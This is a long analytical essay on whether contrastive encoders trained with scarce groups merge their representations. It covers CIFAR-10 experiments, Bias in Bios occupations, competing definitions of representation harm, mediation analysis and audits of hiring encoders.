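The wording of the biographies could also explain the low ratios. Biographies of women attorneys and women paralegals are both full of legal terms and the word "she", while those of men attorneys have the legal terms and "he". If biographies in the two occupations use nearly the same vocabulary, they may differ more by pronoun than by job.

LabHC's published version of the *Bias in Bios* data keeps first names, pronouns and titles, and Maity and colleagues don't mention removing them. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that the names in two texts can dominate the similarity between their representations, and that removing the names improved results on semantic similarity tasks. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) found stereotyped associations between gender and occupation in a contrastive encoder trained on job data.

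Contrastive training rewards an encoder for keeping such cues. Both copies of a biography contain the same pronouns, so gender helps the encoder match them. For a woman surgeon, gender alone would rule out about 34 of the 63 negatives in a typical batch, and occupation alone about 61. The loss therefore favours keeping both, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' result. Occupation is usually more useful than gender, but it helps less in telling a surgeon from a dentist if their biographies use the same phrases.

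Deleting names and pronouns wouldn't remove all signs of gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted them and trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. The best classifier was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" still indicated gender. Men and women may also specialise in different parts of an occupation, in which case some of the distance between them reflects their work.

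### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A balanced comparison is possible for at least some occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues report drawing 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations for their gender classifiers, 42,000 biographies in all. By the corrected counts, only 15 occupations have at least 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the training data. These include surgeons, dentists, physicians and attorneys, but not paralegals, because only 268 paralegals in the whole dataset are men.

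Researchers could train one encoder on equal numbers of men and women surgeons and dentists, and another after removing most of the women surgeons. As in the CIFAR-10 experiment, they would then compare how far women surgeons are from men surgeons and from women dentists in each encoder. The distance to whichever group the women surgeons merge with should fall the most. If neither distance changes much, the 0.95 reflects how the biographies are written or what BERT had already learned. Measuring the same distances in BERT before the contrastive training would help distinguish these two explanations.

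Removing other groups would test the remaining explanations. If women surgeons move closer to men surgeons when men surgeons become scarce, the low ratio may come from repulsion by a large majority. Removing women dentists while keeping all the women surgeons would show whether the dentists are the ones that move.

To test the cues, researchers could repeat the training without names and pronouns. They could also swap the pronouns in a surgeon's biography and see whether its representation moves from the women's side to the men's, much as De-Arteaga and colleagues did to test their occupation classifiers. They would need to run the training several times and calculate uncertainty by resampling people. Reporting the lengths of the mean vectors and the angles between them would show whether the groups had turned toward each other or only become more compact.

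## When closeness between representations counts as a harm

It isn't obvious that anyone is worse off if an encoder places women surgeons closer to women dentists than to men surgeons. Maity and colleagues still call their two distance measures "representation harm" and "gender representation harm". Whether these names fit depends on what the harm consists of, which researchers disagree about.

### Where the term comes from

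Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocation harms from representation harms in a 2017 conference talk, *The Problem With Bias*. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) credits them with the first discussion of allocation harms in machine learning. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines both terms. An allocation harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between social groups. A representation harm arises when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist.

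Crawford took the distinction to a wider audience in December 2017 with *The Trouble with Bias*, a keynote lecture at NIPS, a major machine learning conference. According to notes on the lecture by Packt Hub, a technology news site, Crawford described allocation as immediate and easy to count, because it happens in a single decision. Representation harms are slower and harder to formalise, because they work through attitudes and beliefs. Crawford listed five kinds:

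- stereotyping
- failures of recognition, such as camera software that mistakes Asian faces for blinking ones
- denigration
- under-representation, such as an image search for CEOs that shows almost only men
- ex-nomination, in which a dominant group passes as the unnamed norm

*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) reports another claim from the lecture, that the biases behind representation harms underlie all allocation harms.

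Crawford was concerned with representation in the sense of how systems depict people, while in machine learning a representation is a vector. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) connects the two senses by taking Crawford's proposal to cover differences in how people appear in a feature space, even before anyone trains a model on it. Maity and colleagues cite both works, but it takes a further argument to show that a change in a vector is also a change in how anyone depicts a group.

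### Stereotyping and erasure

Maity and colleagues call the merging of automobiles with trucks an instance of stereotyping, and say it also erases the unique characteristics of the underrepresented group. They cite Abbasi and colleagues for the term "stereotyping", but that paper defines it as something else.

Abbasi and colleagues model a stereotype as a pull toward an exemplar, one member of a group whom people treat as typical of all. If p is a member's position in feature space and c is the exemplar's, the stereotyped position is

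p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

where α measures the strength of the stereotype. At α = 0.5, every member moves halfway to the exemplar, and the straight-line distance between any two members halves. At α = 1, the whole group sits at one point. In a variant, the pull affects only some features. For example, people might generalise one Asian person's skill at maths to all Asians, but not the same person's skill at sport.

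The model describes a group shrinking toward an exemplar, which is one of its own members, rather than merging with another group. The majority doesn't move. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, none of the six scarce classes in the published table shrank, and most spread out slightly. By the definition Maity and colleagues cite, the encoder did not stereotype automobiles, unless it pulled them together along a few features while spreading them out along others.

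Abbasi and colleagues also set out a model from *Stereotypes*, a 2016 economics paper by Pedro Bordalo and others. In this model, people exaggerate whatever distinguishes a group from a comparison group. Let R be the share of the group with some trait divided by the share of the comparison group with it. The perceived share of the group with the trait is then

true share × R^ρ ÷ (the sum of true share × R^ρ over all the alternatives)

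where ρ sets the strength of the stereotype. As an invented example, suppose 10% of women surgeons and 5% of men surgeons operate on children. R is 2 for operating on children and 0.95 for not doing so. With ρ = 2, people would believe that about 33% of women surgeons operate on children. Women surgeons are really twice as likely as men to do this work, but would seem 6.6 times as likely.

A stereotype of this kind makes a group look less like the group it is compared with, while merging makes two groups look more alike. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They define stereotyping as treating a group's members as similar to one another and different from other groups, and treating the trait they supposedly share as a mark of truly belonging. They define erasure as ignoring socially meaningful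 differences, for example by conflating two groups.

On these definitions, merging a scarce group with a larger one is closer to erasure than to stereotyping. Grouping women surgeons with women dentists looks more like stereotyping, because it treats women in different occupations as alike and as different from men in their own occupations.

### The argument in four steps

The case for calling merging a harm to people has four premises:

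1. When a group is scarce in the training data, the encoder moves its representations toward those of another group.
2. This move removes distinctions that matter to the group.
3. Removing them stereotypes or erases the group.
4. Stereotyping and erasure are harms, either in themselves or through their effects.

Maity and colleagues don't set the argument out in this form, but they need all four premises. Their evidence for the first comes from CIFAR-10, which demonstrates the mechanism but not a harm, because placing an automobile's representation near a truck's wrongs no one. The biographies are about people, but without a balanced encoder for comparison, they can't show that scarcity shifted anyone's representation.

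### Whether closeness removes anything that matters

Two groups' representations can move closer together and remain easy to tell apart, so a smaller distance doesn't prove that the encoder has lost a distinction. Someone also has to decide which distinctions matter, and Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, say that identifying harms requires involving people from the affected communities. Women surgeons, for example, might care much more that a system recognises them as surgeons than that it recognises them as women, or the reverse.

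Some closeness is also accurate. Attorneys and paralegals both work in law, and a useful job search should treat them as related. Chien and Danks argue that even a negative association isn't always wrong. They give the example of a system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy. That depiction may correctly describe the current economy and help governments design better policy. Removing the association could lead lenders to approve loans without suitable support.

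Calling a placement distorted requires a standard of correct placement. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish a "construct space", which represents people as a system ideally would, from the "observed space" of measured data. Nobody can observe the construct space, so they assume that different groups look essentially the same there. They call this assumption "We're All Equal" and acknowledge that it sometimes fails. For example, women are on average shorter than men.

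Maity and colleagues use a different standard for CIFAR-10, the distances in an encoder trained on balanced data. This is a sensible baseline for measuring the effect of scarcity, but an encoder trained on balanced data can still place groups incorrectly.

The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. If women and men surgeons look the same in the construct space, a correct encoder would mix them completely. If women surgeons were scarce and merged with men surgeons, the distance ratio would fall below 1. Maity and colleagues count this as harm, even though the women's representations would have moved closer to their correct positions under "We're All Equal".

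### An encoder that ignores gender on purpose

Some researchers deliberately try to mix the representations of women and men. In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) call representations fair if nobody can recover a protected attribute, such as gender, from them. They reverse the sign of a contrastive loss so that training mixes people who differ in that attribute, while other terms keep apart the classes a system needs to predict, such as professions. If this works perfectly, the representations of women surgeons end up among those of men surgeons.

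Maity and colleagues, by contrast, describe both possible placements of women surgeons as undesirable. One defence of this view is that merging caused by scarce data affects the groups less evenly than deliberate mixing does. If the encoder learns features common in men's biographies well but those found mainly in women's biographies poorly, only the women's representations lose detail. A patient searching for a surgical speciality that is common among women but rare among men could then get worse results. An encoder designed to hide gender would not necessarily cause this problem.

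Gender can also be relevant in itself. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a photograph of women suffragists marching, which a system tags with "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are correct, but they leave out that the women were protesting against an injustice they suffered as women. Katzman and colleagues count this as erasure.

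They also argue that the right trade-off partly depends on the use. A social media company might remove tags to avoid stereotyping people, while developers of image descriptions for blind users might worry more about erasure. Hiding gender is reasonable in a system that ranks job applicants, but it would defeat the purpose of a search for the first women surgeons in a historical archive.

Hiding gender in a representation doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Shen, Han and colleagues compared several methods on two tasks, judging the sentiment of tweets and predicting people's professions, and found no correlation between how well the representations hid protected attributes and how equally the classifiers performed across groups. So the fact that a model places women surgeons close to men surgeons isn't enough to establish either harm or fairness.

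### Whether a vector can depict anyone

Users almost never see a system's vectors, so it is doubtful that a vector itself counts as stereotyping or erasure. Katzman and colleagues attribute representational harms to outputs that change how people understand a group and, as a result, the group's standing in society. They study image tags, which, unlike vectors, people often read directly.

Corvi and colleagues rely on speech act theory, which distinguishes the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. The purpose of saying "Can you pass the salt?" is to make a request, and one effect may be that somebody passes the salt. They apply this distinction to language systems by treating stereotyping and erasure as things a system does with its outputs. The harm is that those outputs have the effect of entrenching a harmful social hierarchy.

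On this account, a vector inside a system can at most cause a later output that stereotypes, because the vector itself is not a statement to anyone. Corvi and colleagues also consider only language, and only particular outputs rather than statistical patterns across many outputs. They believe their framework could extend to such patterns with some adaptation.

Abbasi and colleagues consider stereotypes harmful whatever their consequences for machine learning. They repeat an example from Crawford, who argues that representing Black people as inherently more criminal is a harm whether or not anyone makes hiring decisions on that basis. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also treats associations between gender and certain concepts in word vectors as reflecting representation harm.

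Crawford's example is persuasive largely because the association with crime is degrading. Being close to dentists isn't degrading, so the example doesn't show that every unwanted closeness is a harm.

A better reply is that some systems, such as search engines that rank documents by their vectors, use distances to decide what people see. If the vectors for women surgeons lie too close to those for dentists, a search for "surgeon" might rank the women lower and show mostly men. Katzman and colleagues mention a similar case, in which searches for "doctor" returned more images of men than of women. In the surgeon example, the search results would be the harmful depiction, and merging would be one of its causes. But a small change in distance may not change the ranking, so researchers would have to check the search results directly.

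### Harm in outputs or in people's minds

Chien and Danks think that representation harm lies in changes to people's beliefs, feelings and other mental states that may leave someone worse off, and that most definitions wrongly locate it in behaviour. They reviewed the kinds of representation harm that researchers commonly list and found that all but one, the denial of self-identification, refer to observable behaviour, which they consider only evidence of harm. For instance, an applicant whom a system labels a credit risk may still get the loan, and so suffer no allocation harm, but think less of themselves because of the label.

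They also object that definitions based on behaviour seem to assume that people believe any biased output they see. People reason critically and have their own experiences, so an output's effect on its audience needs to be investigated.

These views lead to different conclusions about the same system. Suppose a job site's encoder places women attorneys near women paralegals, and the site therefore recommends paralegal jobs to women attorneys. For Corvi and colleagues, this recommendation can entrench a hierarchy as soon as the site produces it, even if every recipient ignores it. For Chien and Danks, harm requires a change in a person's mind. One change they list is considering fewer options, such as a narrower range of occupations. They suggest measuring it with existing psychological questionnaires, such as the Decision Regret Scale. A tiny effect on one woman's likelihood of applying for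 a job may not call for action, but the combined effect on many women could.

Checking outputs is easier than studying minds, but it risks counting recommendations as harmful when they affect nobody. Studying individual minds can miss harm to a group's standing, which, according to Katzman and colleagues, affects all its members. It is also hard to put into practice. Chien and Danks point out that surveying users after every interaction would annoy them and bias their answers, so they expect that researchers will often have to infer mental changes from behaviour.

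*Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked participants about both personal discomfort and harm to society, in case they objected to a stereotype on behalf of others. The two sets of answers were very strongly correlated. But this evidence concerns reactions to a system's behaviour, and the distance between two vectors is not a harm by itself under either view.

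### Whether the harm depends on later decisions

Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology, 54 of them about word or sentence vectors. They found that in many papers, the concern with stereotypes rests on hypothetical later effects, such as unfair filtering of job applications. Thirty papers gave allocation harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

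They recommend treating representation harms as harmful in their own right, because language helps to maintain social hierarchies. For example, European colonisers portrayed the languages of non-white speakers as deficient, which helped to justify colonial violence. This is a good reason to care about depictions even when they don't affect any particular decision. But it is still a reason based on consequences, though broader and slower ones. Chien and Danks also complain that research often leaves it unclear whether a depiction causes inequality or merely reflects it.

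Abbasi and colleagues used artificial data to test whether stereotypes also change decisions. In one experiment, they generated 2,000 artificial people, chose the person with the lowest outcome as the exemplar and pulled the disadvantaged group toward that person. The stronger the pull, the lower the outcomes that a regression model predicted for the group. The predictions fell because the exemplar had the lowest outcome, and a pull toward the person with the highest outcome would have raised them.

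In another experiment, they exaggerated the association between being Asian and being good at maths, and a classifier then selected more Asian candidates for job interviews. Corvi and colleagues include flattering stereotypes, such as the "model minority" myth, in their definition. If such a stereotype is harmful, the reason can't be that it reduced the group's chances of an interview. Fair or even favourable decisions therefore don't rule out a representation harm, and by the same reasoning a wrong decision doesn't prove one.

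### Which placement is worse

Katzman and colleagues describe image taggers that systematically labeled pictures of women doctors "nurse." They explain that such a system has learned to link the occupation with gender, so it treats a woman who works in medicine as a nurse. The closest parallel in the biographies is placing women attorneys near women paralegals, because paralegals assist attorneys and usually have lower status. Placing women surgeons near women dentists is less clearly demeaning.

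Grouping people by gender could still be unfair if it merged women surgeons with women dentists while men surgeons stayed distinct from men dentists, because the encoder would then recognise men's professions more reliably than women's. Merging women surgeons with men surgeons would preserve the profession of both. For any system meant to recognise professions, merging by gender is therefore the more serious wrong. Merging women with men in the same profession is worse mainly when gender is relevant to the task, or when the encoder loses information that only the women's biographies contain.

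However, a low gender distance ratio doesn't establish that gender stereotyping has occurred. Under Corvi and colleagues' definition, stereotyping also involves treating some trait as a mark of belonging to the group, and a distance doesn't identify any trait. Maity and colleagues say that a ratio below 1 can be read as a "warning sign" of gender stereotyping, which is more accurate than their later statement that ratios between different occupations should be above 1 when there is no representation harm.

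### From a distance ratio to evidence of harm

Katzman and colleagues sort measures of unfairness in image tagging into five families, one of which examines a system's internal representations. They show that researchers can use each family to study any of four harms: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and "reifying" groups (treating their boundaries as natural and fixed). Choosing a measure therefore doesn't determine which harm it detects. For example, a shorter distance between the representations of women and men surgeons could come from erasure or from a successful attempt to hide gender.

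The gender distance ratio also sorts everyone into men and women, which is the kind of fixed boundary that Katzman and colleagues warn about. Using it to detect one representation harm can therefore contribute to another.

Developers may find such measures hard to use. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems based on large language models. They were often unable to use the publicly available tools, in some cases because the tools didn't meaningfully measure what they wanted to know.

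A developer who wants to know whether a job site harms women attorneys would need to measure more than the distance between representations. The developer could compare the jobs the site recommends when it uses a balanced encoder with those it recommends when it uses an encoder trained on few women attorneys. The developer could also show women attorneys both sets of recommendations and ask which jobs they would consider applying for.

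## From merged representations to wrong decisions

If an encoder places automobiles close to trucks, a classifier built on it may label more automobiles as trucks. Scarcity can also cause this mistake without changing the encoder, because a classifier whose own labelled examples include very few automobiles learns that "truck" is nearly always more likely to be correct. Maity and colleagues separate these two effects of scarcity with causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that doesn't. Here, the cause is scarcity, the intermediate step is the encoder, and the outcome is how often the classifier makes a particular mistake.

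### Splitting the mistakes between encoder and classifier

Maity and colleagues reused the encoders from the CIFAR-10 experiment. They trained a linear classifier on three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, about 750 per class, and counted its mistakes on the remaining quarter. To make automobiles scarce for the classifier as well, they kept only 1% of the 750 automobile photographs, or seven or eight.

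Let E(encoder, classifier) be the share of automobiles that the system labels as trucks. The first word in the brackets describes the encoder's training data and the second the classifier's. Maity and colleagues trained three combinations: (balanced, balanced), (scarce, balanced) and (scarce, scarce). The effects of scarcity are then

total effect = E(scarce, scarce) − E(balanced, balanced)

indirect effect = E(scarce, balanced) − E(balanced, balanced)

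direct effect = E(scarce, scarce) − E(scarce, balanced)

The indirect effect is the change from replacing only the encoder. The direct effect is the further change from also replacing the classifier's data, and the two add up to the total effect.

With SimCLR, the total effect on labelling automobiles as trucks was 0.798, which means that the system with scarcity at both stages labelled about 80 more of every 100 automobiles as trucks than the balanced system did. The indirect effect was 0.062, or about 8% of the total, and the direct effect was the remaining 0.736.

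The encoder still matters despite the 8% figure. A classifier trained on seven or eight automobiles and 750 trucks is at an extreme disadvantage, but a developer can often correct this by labelling more automobiles. That leaves only the indirect effect, which the developer can remove only by changing the encoder.

Even when the classifier was trained on balanced labels, using an encoder trained with a scarce class lowered accuracy on that class by between 7.9 percentage points (trucks) and 15.5 points (deer). Maity and colleagues chose the training data at both stages, so they avoid the usual worry in mediation analysis that a hidden factor caused both the intermediate step and the outcome. Their experiment is good evidence that scarcity in contrastive training causes harm that balanced labels don't repair.

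### Another order gives another split

The 8% depends on replacing the encoder first and the classifier's data second. Maity and colleagues note that this isn't the standard decomposition, which goes the other way:

total effect = [E(balanced, scarce) − E(balanced, balanced)] + [E(scarce, scarce) − E(balanced, scarce)]

The second bracket is now the encoder's contribution. Calculating it requires a fourth combination, a balanced encoder with a classifier trained on few automobiles, which the paper doesn't report.

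The two orders give the same result only if a worse encoder does the same damage regardless of the classifier's data. If the fourth combination labelled 60 more of every 100 automobiles as trucks than the balanced system did, the encoder's part would be 0.198, or 25% of the total. If it labelled 79 more, the encoder's part would be 0.008, or 1%.

Either result is plausible. A good encoder may form such clear clusters that seven labeled automobiles are enough to locate the automobile cluster. A worse encoder would then do more harm when labels are scarce. But a classifier trained on so few automobiles may label most others as trucks whatever the encoder does, so a worse encoder could do little further harm.

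### Whether merging explains the encoder's part

The indirect effect comes from comparing two whole encoders, so it includes everything that is worse about the one trained with few automobiles. Merging is one possible defect, but that encoder may also have learned the features of automobiles weakly or place new automobiles less consistently. It also had about 10% fewer training photographs overall. Maity and colleagues attribute the whole indirect effect to representation harm, but their design can't separate merging from the other possible causes.

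If merging were the main cause, the classes that moved furthest should lose the most accuracy. The conference slides by Maity and colleagues contain the data to check this for six classes. For each one, the table below gives the fall in distance to its closest class and the accuracy lost through the encoder. The last two columns show how much of that loss comes from mistaking the class for its closest class more often, and how much comes from mistaking it for one of the four classes that the slides leave out (birds, cats, dogs and frogs). The figures in the last column are the lost accuracy minus the published mistakes.

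| Scarce class | Closest class | Fall in distance | Accuracy lost (points) | Mistaken for closest class | Mistaken for the four other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Horse | 5% | 15.5 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Horse | Deer | 15% | 12.8 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Ship | Airplane | 11% | 11.8 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Automobile | Truck | 22% | 9.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Airplane | Ship | 6% | 9.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Truck | Automobile | 17% | 7.9 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

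Across the six classes, the correlation between movement toward the closest class and lost accuracy is about −0.5. If merging explained the lost accuracy, the correlation should be positive. Deer moved the least but lost the most accuracy, and deer, horses and ships all lost more than automobiles, which moved the most.

This comparison is not an entirely fair test of the merging explanation, because more than half of the accuracy lost on deer came from mistaking them for animals missing from the slides. Deer may have moved a little toward several animals at once, which would cause many mistakes without much change in the distance to horses. Counting only mistakes for the closest class gives a correlation of about +0.5. But with six classes, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so neither figure is conclusive.

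Deer and horses allow a cleaner comparison because both experiments use the same balanced encoder as the baseline. The distance between deer and horses fell by 15% when horses were scarce and by 5% when deer were scarce, but mistakes rose by almost the same amount, 5.6 and 5.5 points. The starting distance can't explain this, since it was the same in both experiments.

A difference in spread might explain it. When scarce, deer spread out by about 13% and horses by 7%, and a classifier's mistakes depend on spread as well as distance. In an invented example, automobiles and trucks each form a bell curve along the line between their means, which are three standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between the means puts 6.7% of each class on the wrong side. Moving the means 20% closer raises this to 11.5%, and so does increasing the spread of both classes by 25% instead. In the six CIFAR-10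 classes, lost accuracy correlates more strongly with spread (about 0.7) than with movement, though this correlation is also too weak to be significant.

SimSiam's indirect effects also don't match the distances. The effect for automobiles labelled as trucks was 0.145, more than twice SimCLR's, although automobiles had moved less (a distance ratio of 0.834 compared with 0.78). Deer and horses had the lowest ratio of any pair with SimSiam but the smallest effects on average (0.075 and 0.039, compared with 0.111 and 0.072 for airplanes and ships, which had moved less).

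Maity and colleagues emphasise that the extra mistakes mostly involve similar classes. Among the six classes in the slides, each scarce class was most often mistaken for the one it had moved toward. But an encoder that had become generally worse would also confuse the classes that look most alike, such as automobiles and trucks.

A more direct test would change only the distance. Researchers could take the encoder trained with few automobiles and shift all the automobile vectors away from the trucks until the average distance matched that of the balanced encoder. They would then retrain the classifier and count its mistakes again. The mistakes that disappeared would be due to the smaller distance, and the rest to other defects.

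### How self-supervised encoders can be more robust and still fail a scarce class

Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with these losses. They compared encoders trained with labels to encoders trained by self-supervised methods, which use no labels and include SimSiam and the contrastive method MoCo v2. For each kind, they trained one encoder on balanced data and another on the same number of photographs with very unequal class sizes. They then trained a linear classifier with balanced labels and measured average accuracy across classes.

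Imbalance consistently cost the self-supervised encoders less. In one comparison on ImageNet, the rarest class was 1/250 as common as the most common one.

| Training photographs | MoCo v2, balanced | MoCo v2, imbalanced | With labels, balanced | With labels, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | 50.4% | 49.5% | 54.3% | 52.9% |
| 14,000 | 30.8% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 24.9% |

"More robust" here means that accuracy falls less, not that it is higher. With 116,000 photographs, the encoder trained with labels was still more accurate on imbalanced data.

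An average over all classes can hide a large loss in one of them. In the CIFAR-10 mediation analysis, accuracy on automobiles fell by 9.5 points when they were scarce, but if the other nine classes were unaffected, the average would fall by only about one point. Liu and colleagues found similar drops in average accuracy. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, five classes had 5,000 photographs each and the other five had 50. SimSiam's average accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 85.8% for a balanced dataset of the same total size. The common classes had about twice as many photographs as in the balanced dataset, so gains on those classes may have offset part of the loss on the rare ones.

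The two papers also make different comparisons. Liu and colleagues ask whether imbalance hurts self-supervised encoders less than encoders trained with labels. Maity and colleagues ask whether it hurts contrastive encoders at all, and they trained no encoders with labels for comparison. Both can be true, and Maity and colleagues similarly say that the earlier work shows reduced harm but doesn't rule harm out.

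Liu and colleagues attribute the robustness to what encoders learn from common classes. In their simplified model, two common classes differ along one direction, but members of both also vary strongly along a second. The rare class stands out only along the second. An encoder trained with labels learns the first direction, because this is enough to separate the common classes, and overfits to the few rare examples. A self-supervised encoder learns both directions because the data vary along both, so it can recognise the rare class. Liu and colleagues prove this for high-dimensional data.

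One experiment tested the idea with artificial images made from CIFAR-10 photographs. In five common classes of 5,000 images each, the left half determined the class and the right half came from a random photograph. In five rare classes of ten images each, the left half was blank and the right half determined the class. A classifier for the rare classes reached 70.1% accuracy on SimCLR's representations and 44.3% on those of an encoder trained with labels. It reached 36.5% on those of an encoder trained with labels on the rare images alone, about the same as with a network with random weights.

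In this test, the common images already contained the features the encoder needed for the rare classes. If the random right halves came from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, about 12,500 of them showed the same kinds of object as the rare images. The result therefore shows that self-supervised learning can pick up a feature that supervised learning could ignore, provided the feature is common somewhere in the data. Common images don't help the encoder learn a feature found only in the rare class.

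This condition fits the pattern of mistakes among vehicles. From truck images, the encoder can learn what distinguishes an automobile from a frog, but not what distinguishes it from a truck. When automobile images are scarce, a classifier could therefore keep most of its accuracy in telling automobiles from animals but lose it in telling them from trucks, as happened in the mediation analysis.

The robustness probably doesn't extend to contrastive learning with labels, so whether an encoder is trained with labels can matter as much as whether its loss is contrastive. According to *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), this method typically performs poorly when a few classes dominate, because the many negatives from large classes distort the representations and harm the small classes. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025)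 similarly reports that large classes often take up a disproportionate part of the space, with complete collapse in the most severe cases.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The closest equivalent to the CIFAR-10 test that uses data about people is predicting occupations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies. Maity and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the representations from their SimCSE encoder. They couldn't repeat the mediation analysis because they had no balanced encoder, so they report only how the classifier's mistakes differ between occupations and between women and men.

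Of all 28 occupations, the classifier did worst on paralegals. It recognised 14% of the women and 11% of the men, and labelled 66% of the women and 61% of the men as attorneys. The test data include only about 67 male paralegals, so the small gender differences could be due to chance. The mistake affects both women and men in an occupation with few biographies.

Paralegals could be misclassified as attorneys even with a perfect encoder, although the error looks similar to labelling automobiles as trucks. Attorneys outnumber paralegals by about 18 to 1. Suppose the wording of a biography is five times as common among paralegals as among attorneys. The person is still nearly four times as likely to be an attorney as a paralegal, so a classifier that maximizes accuracy should guess "attorney".

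The classifier was about equally accurate for women and men surgeons, but its mistakes tended to label the women as dentists and the men as physicians. Comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference. The pattern matches the representations, which place women surgeons closer to women dentists than to men surgeons (a gender distance ratio of 0.95), though it could also reflect real differences in what the biographies describe.

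The shares of women in these occupations don't explain the pattern. Women make up about half of physicians but only about a third of dentists, so a classifier that used gender as a clue should favor "physician" for a woman. Maity and colleagues also weighted the training data so that women and men counted equally within each occupation.

The classifier doesn't make a matching mistake with women attorneys. The encoder places them closer to women paralegals than to men attorneys, but the classifier doesn't label them as paralegals noticeably more often than it does the men. Maity and colleagues suggest that the classifier uses only the features most relevant to occupation, while the distance between representations depends on all features. If so, a search engine that ranks people directly by distance could be more affected than a trained classifier, because it wouldn't filter out gender.

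The rarity of paralegals could also explain why the classifier doesn't mislabel women attorneys as paralegals. It recognises so few actual paralegals that it hardly ever predicts "paralegal", so it has little opportunity to make this mistake. The absence of the mistake is therefore only weak evidence that the closeness is harmless.

Similar gaps occur without contrastive training. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose work predates SimCSE, found that differences in accuracy between women and men correlated with the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. They warn that this could make the imbalance worse. For example, if 15% of surgeons are women, and a recruiting system recognises 60% of women surgeons and 70% of men surgeons, women would make up only about 13% of the surgeons it finds.

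### What reweighting the classifier repaired

Maity and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the biographies when training the classifier, leaving the encoder unchanged. The first counts every biography equally. The second gives women and men the same total weight within each occupation, so each female surgeon counts almost six times as much as each male surgeon. The third also gives every occupation the same total weight, so a paralegal counts, on average, about 18 times as much as an attorney.

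Weighting by gender removed most of the gap between women and men for nurses but only reduced it for DJs and models, and a large gap remained for rappers. Female DJs, for instance, were still mistaken for composers much more often than male DJs. DJs, models and rappers are all small occupations that are at least 85% one gender.

Giving every occupation equal weight made little further difference to the gender gaps but helped small occupations. The classifier had often labelled interior designers as architects, and equal weighting removed most of these errors. It also reduced the errors for paralegals, though some remained.

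Much of the damage to small occupations therefore came from the classifier's training data rather than the encoder, as with the large direct effect for automobiles. The source of the remaining mistakes is less clear. The encoder may have merged the groups, but some paralegals' biographies may also read like attorneys', and no weighting can add the information missing from little more than a thousand examples. Equal weights also lead the classifier to mislabel more attorneys, because it predicts "paralegal" more readily.

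### Audits of encoders for hiring and images

Audits from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure unequal outcomes or associations with gender. To detect merging caused by scarcity, an audit would have to compare encoders trained on different numbers of people from the same group.

*ConFit v2* (2025) compares differently trained encoders that match résumés to jobs, but it varies the information in the résumés rather than the size of a group. Adding gender to the training data widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%, or about 6% when training used harder negatives. Only about 15% of the résumés had gender information.

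*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) examines a system that ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between their résumés and a job description. The paper compares each candidate's rank and score before and after changes to protected characteristics. This test can show that a protected characteristic affects the ranking, but it wouldn't detect that an encoder confuses paralegals with attorneys regardless of gender, because the error would affect both versions of the résumé equally.

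Other studies test whether gender can be predicted from the representations. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tests nine text encoders on 24,000 artificial résumés. Classifiers predicted gender with at least 96.9% accuracy from the original biographies, and with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy after names, pronouns and titles were removed. After the removal, accuracy was slightly lower for a version of the language model MPNet with further contrastive training (75.4%) than for the original MPNet (77.0%). The dataset has equal numbers of women and men, so these results do not measure the effects of underrepresentation.

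Yadav's comparison of men's and women's biographies didn't include rankings or distances to related occupations. Yadav also cautions that biased representations don't prove that a search system's rankings are biased. Research on language models supports this caution. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) describes one earlier study in which bias inside a model carried over to later tasks and another in which it didn't. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes such conflicts to researchers using different measures for the model and for the task.

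Some employers may screen applicants with chat models instead of encoders, and these models need separate tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onward favoured women or showed no gap. The study measures only which applicants the models select, so it does not show whether they merge groups.

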